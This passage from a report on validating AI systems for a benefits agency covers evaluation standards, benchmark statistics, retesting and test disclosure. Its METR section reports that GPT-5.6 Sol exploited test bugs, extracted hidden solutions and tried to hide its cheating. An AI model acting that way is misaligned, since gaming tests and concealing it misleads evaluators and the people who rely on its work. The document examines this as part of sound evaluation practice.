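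A third draft, NIST's AI 800-2, comes closer to a reporting standard for evaluations. It covers language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies to automated benchmarks, whether the developer or an outsider runs them, so an outside validator who also has people read files or attacks the system by hand would have to add to it.

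### One score for six different sources

Zhao and colleagues use their own benchmark, CatchBench, to show how a combined score can mislead. One part tests methods for spotting AI agents with more permissions than their task needs, such as an agent that can email anyone although it only has to write to one lawyer. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

The benchmark scores each method by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of real problems that the method flagged):

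F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. The agency's model has a precision of 30% and a recall of 75%, so its F1 is 0.45 / 1.05, or 0.43. Holding every claim would give a precision of 2% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.04. F1 excludes the 37,800 honest claims that the agency correctly paid, so the rarity of fraud doesn't inflate F1 the way it inflates accuracy.

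One method on CatchBench combines five rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. It scores 0.654 overall, against 0.601 for a baseline that flags every configuration. The results vary much more by source, with most sources named after the agent software or dataset involved.

| Source | Combined rules | Flag everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 |
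| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 |
| MCP | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 |
| InjecAgent | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 |
| SWE-agent | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 |
| Synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 |
| All six | 0.654 | 0.601 | +0.053 |

The baseline varies because some sources contain far more problems than others. Flagging everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *s* of configurations with too many permissions, so its F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). The baseline scores in the table imply that *s* is about 8% for n8n and 62% for the synthetic configurations. The rules score lowest on n8n, but they also improve most on the baseline there. On MCP and SWE-agent, flagging everything scores slightly higher than the rules.

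Even the score of 0.961 on InjecAgent is weak evidence that the rules work, because a method that looks only at the order in which a configuration lists its contents scores 1.000 there. That order evidently reveals the answers because of how the dataset was assembled.

The reference answers came from four different processes. A language model judged the configurations from CrewAI, n8n and MCP, and the other three sources each used a process of their own. An average across all six sources therefore mixes four definitions of "too many permissions". A buyer should look instead at the result for the source most like its own agents, though even that result may not carry over to a new system.

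Zhao and colleagues fixed the version of every piece of software the benchmark uses, and a rerun reproduced the output exactly. The match rules out a mistake in copying the figures but can't show that the reference answers are right.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A validator may need to read what a system did before scoring it. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

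According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (under two working days to more than five working years).

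The way cheating runs are counted can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts 100 runs on tasks of one length, succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 40, and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 / 80) if those runs are left out. These tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule, shorter under the second, and exactly at the horizon under the third.

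How to score cheating depends on what the result will be used for. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure, because the model can't copy a solution to a real task when none exists. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so this rule may understate its abilities, which matters to someone assessing danger. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do.

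The higher figures, 71 and 270 hours, also extend the trend far beyond the data, since the tasks take people at most about a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the highest estimate exceeds the range in which METR trusts its test. According to The Decoder, METR doesn't regard any of the values as reliable. Reporting all three with that warning is more useful than choosing one.

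All three also depend on which runs METR recognised as cheating, because an unnoticed cheat would count as an honest success. The *CAISI Research Blog* mentions that NIST's AI centre has built AI tools to search transcripts of agents' runs for this kind of behaviour. The agency's validator faces a similar risk if, for example, she names a test file "should_be_held.pdf" and the language model can read the name. She would find this out only by reading the run's transcript.

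METR's report also states that OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited reasoning, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR still published an unfavourable result, which is some evidence that the review didn't suppress the main finding, but readers can't tell what else METR might have published without the review.

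### Twenty failures in two patterns

Suppose the validator writes 50 scenarios for the benefits agency, such as "self-employed claimant with two jobs" or "undated payslip sent with a paper form". She makes 20 variants of each by changing names, amounts and dates. The system fails 20 of the 1,000 runs, so its pass rate is 98%, but two very different systems could have this same pass rate.

| | System A | System B |
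|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One scenario fails in all 20 variants | Twenty scenarios fail in one variant each |
| Runs passed | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Scenarios with no failure | 49 of 50 (98%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

System A probably has a single fault. If the scenario is an undated payslip sent with a paper form, every claimant who sends one gets a wrong decision, and a dishonest claimant can exploit the fault repeatedly. If 1% of the agency's claims fit the scenario, that is 400 wrong decisions a quarter, all affecting people who use paper forms. The agency can send those claims to caseworkers until the supplier fixes the software. Running the system several times and taking the most common answer would not help, because the answer is wrong every time.

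System B has no single scenario to keep away from the software. The validator should first run each of the 20 failed variants about 30 more times. If a variant fails every time, some detail in it triggers the fault, and she can look for that detail. If it fails only occasionally, the system is more generally unreliable. Repeated runs might then catch many of the errors, but a caseworker may have to check every claim.

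The two patterns also call for different intervals. If all 1,000 runs were independent, 20 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%. But system A's 20 failures amount to a single discovery about one scenario, and the other 19 variants added almost nothing to it. If *ρ* measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then 50 scenarios with 20 variants each are worth about

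1,000 / (1 + 19*ρ*)

independent runs. For system B, *ρ* is close to zero and the test is worth about 1,000 runs. For system A, *ρ* is 1 and the test is worth only 50. One failure in 50 is compatible with anything from 0.05% to 10.6% of scenarios failing, provided that the 50 were a random selection of the scenarios that matter. The validator would have learned more about system A from 200 scenarios with five variants each.

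Real results usually fall between these two extremes. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST guidance suggests that generalised linear mixed models can measure the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely, if the evaluator specifies them correctly. These models can separate differences between scenarios from differences between runs of the same scenario. Even without one, a validator can list the number of failures for each scenario so that readers can see how they are distributed.

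### What a pass supports, and when it expires

If version 2.3 passes, the agency can say that this version, with these settings, met these criteria on these cases in the month of the test. If the cases were randomly selected, it can add a margin of error and, if no case failed, an upper limit on the failure rate, as with the clean sample of holds. It can't say that the system is "validated" in general, because someone may change the system after the test.

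| Change | Results that no longer count | Results that may still count |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases model 2.4 | Everything that depends on the scores | Tests of the separate date-checking software, if nobody changed it |
| The agency lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 | The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | Tests of how the score responds to a single input |
| The agency redesigns the claim form | Tests on past claims, and error rates by group | Date tests that don't depend on the form |
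| The limit in R1 falls from 365 days to 180 | The required results for the old date cases | Tests for nationality bias |
| High scores stop payments without a caseworker | Any result that relied on caseworkers catching errors | Tests of the model alone |

The last change is easy to miss because it doesn't alter the software. The model makes the same errors, but more of them now reach claimants.

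Laws can require new tests on a schedule, after a system changes, or both. Cen and Alur (2024) list several examples. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after that. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Canada's directive on federal automated decisions calls for reviews on a schedule and after changes.

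With only an annual deadline, a supplier can change the model the day after the audit and rely on the old result for another 364 days. A rule based only on announced changes misses gradual shifts, such as more claimants moving into casual work. The agency should use both triggers and add a third for any unexplained shift in its monthly comparison of live scores. It should print the expiry date and the list of disqualifying changes on the first page of the report. Amironesei and Dunietz similarly recommend that documentation presented as current match the latest version of the model and, if it includes information from after release, show when it was last updated.

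### When the developer and the validator disagree

Suppose the supplier reports that its model decides 95% of test claims correctly, while the validator finds 88%. A reviewer would first check whether they tested the same thing. The validator's 400 claims break down as follows.

| | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Paper forms | 100 | 67 | 67% |
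| Total | 400 | 352 | 88% |

If the supplier tested only online forms, its results agree completely with those of the validator, who deliberately included many paper forms. If 10% of the agency's claims arrive on paper, the best estimate for the agency is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 67%, or 92.2%, which neither the supplier nor the validator reported.

If the gap remains on the same kind of claims, each side should run the other's cases. Suppliers often complain, sometimes fairly, that the validator used the wrong settings, so she should give the supplier a fixed time to show this from her logs. If they disagree about the reference answers, someone who doesn't know which side proposed which answer can choose between them. Both sides should also disclose how many tests they ran, since the supplier may have reported its best result and the validator her most striking.

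Averaging 95% and 88% would be a mistake because it treats a difference in method as random error. The weight of each side's evidence also depends on the claim. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that something always happens, but when estimating an error rate, the larger and more representative sample should usually count for more, whoever collected it.

If nobody can explain the gap before the agency has to decide, the agency should plan for the less favourable result wherever an error would stop someone's income. If the validator turns out to be wrong, the agency will have wasted some caseworkers' time, which is easier to put right than months of missed rent.

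### From a finding to a change

The agency can respond to a finding by correcting, restricting or withdrawing the system. The choice depends mainly on whether it can locate the fault and whether it can recognise the affected claims in advance.

Suppose the validator finds that the software rejects payslips exactly 365 days old. The cause is a wrong comparison in one line of code, so the supplier can correct it within days. Suppose instead that the software assigns today's date to undated payslips on paper forms, and the repair will take months. The agency can then restrict the system by sending these claims, which are easy to recognise, to caseworkers.

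The test on pairs of files indicated that the language model recommends holds more often for foreign nationals. Restricting the model's use wouldn't solve this, because nobody can tell which real files the bias will affect. Sending all foreign nationals' files to caseworkers would itself make nationality affect how the agency handles a claim. The agency should withdraw the model until a new version passes the test on new pairs of files.

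Each finding needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline, and a test to show when the problem is gone. Someone must also have the authority to switch the system off. Otherwise a serious finding can remain "under review" while the holds continue.

Fixing the software doesn't change past decisions, so the agency should also search its records back to the day the faulty version went live, reopen the claims with 365-day-old payslips and pay any money it owes.

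The agency also needs a plan for withdrawing a model. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that a model's documentation may cover how the organisation will notify people, delete data and move dependent systems to something else. The agency shouldn't delete the withdrawn model itself until claimants can no longer appeal, since a reviewer may need it to replay decisions.

### How much of a test to publish

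Readers of a report can check more if the validator publishes every test case, but there are good reasons not to. A supplier can train its next model on published cases, which raises the score without making the system better on other claims. Dishonest claimants can learn from published attacks what works. Cases adapted from real files may reveal who the claimants are. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge the general problem that evaluation results can help attackers as well as buyers who are judging a model.

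Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Xiao and Cai found the tax benchmark's skipped instruction because they could read its cases and its scoring program. If a secret test contains such a mistake, a supplier may fail unfairly and be unable to prove it.

NIST discloses part of each test in its AITE testing programme. For a task about reading genome data, the *AITE Overview* gives the test plan, the number of trials (10,000) and the measure of error. NIST publishes the results but protects the data and models that participants submit. It also warns that scores on these few tasks may not match performance on new data, and that a result is not an endorsement.

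The benefits agency could go further than this without giving away the test:

- Publish the types of case, the number of each, the scoring rule and the results by type.
- Publish a hash of the complete set before the test, so that nobody can change the cases afterwards without detection.
- Let a second reviewer, whom the supplier doesn't choose, read the whole set in confidence and check the reference answers.
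- Show the supplier each case it failed, then retire those cases and write new ones.
- Describe the kinds of attack and how often each succeeded, but withhold working examples until the agency has fixed the fault.
- Publish the full set once a new one has replaced it, without personal details.

The public still has to trust the second reviewer, so partial disclosure is weaker evidence than a test anyone can rerun. The agency can avoid this compromise for some tests, such as the date cases for R1, by publishing them in full. If the supplier then corrects how its software handles payslips of 364, 365 and 366 days, claimants benefit, and the validator can use a few new dates to check that the correction is general. Secrecy is justified mainly for fraud scores and language models, where a system can memorise the answers to a test without getting better at the task.
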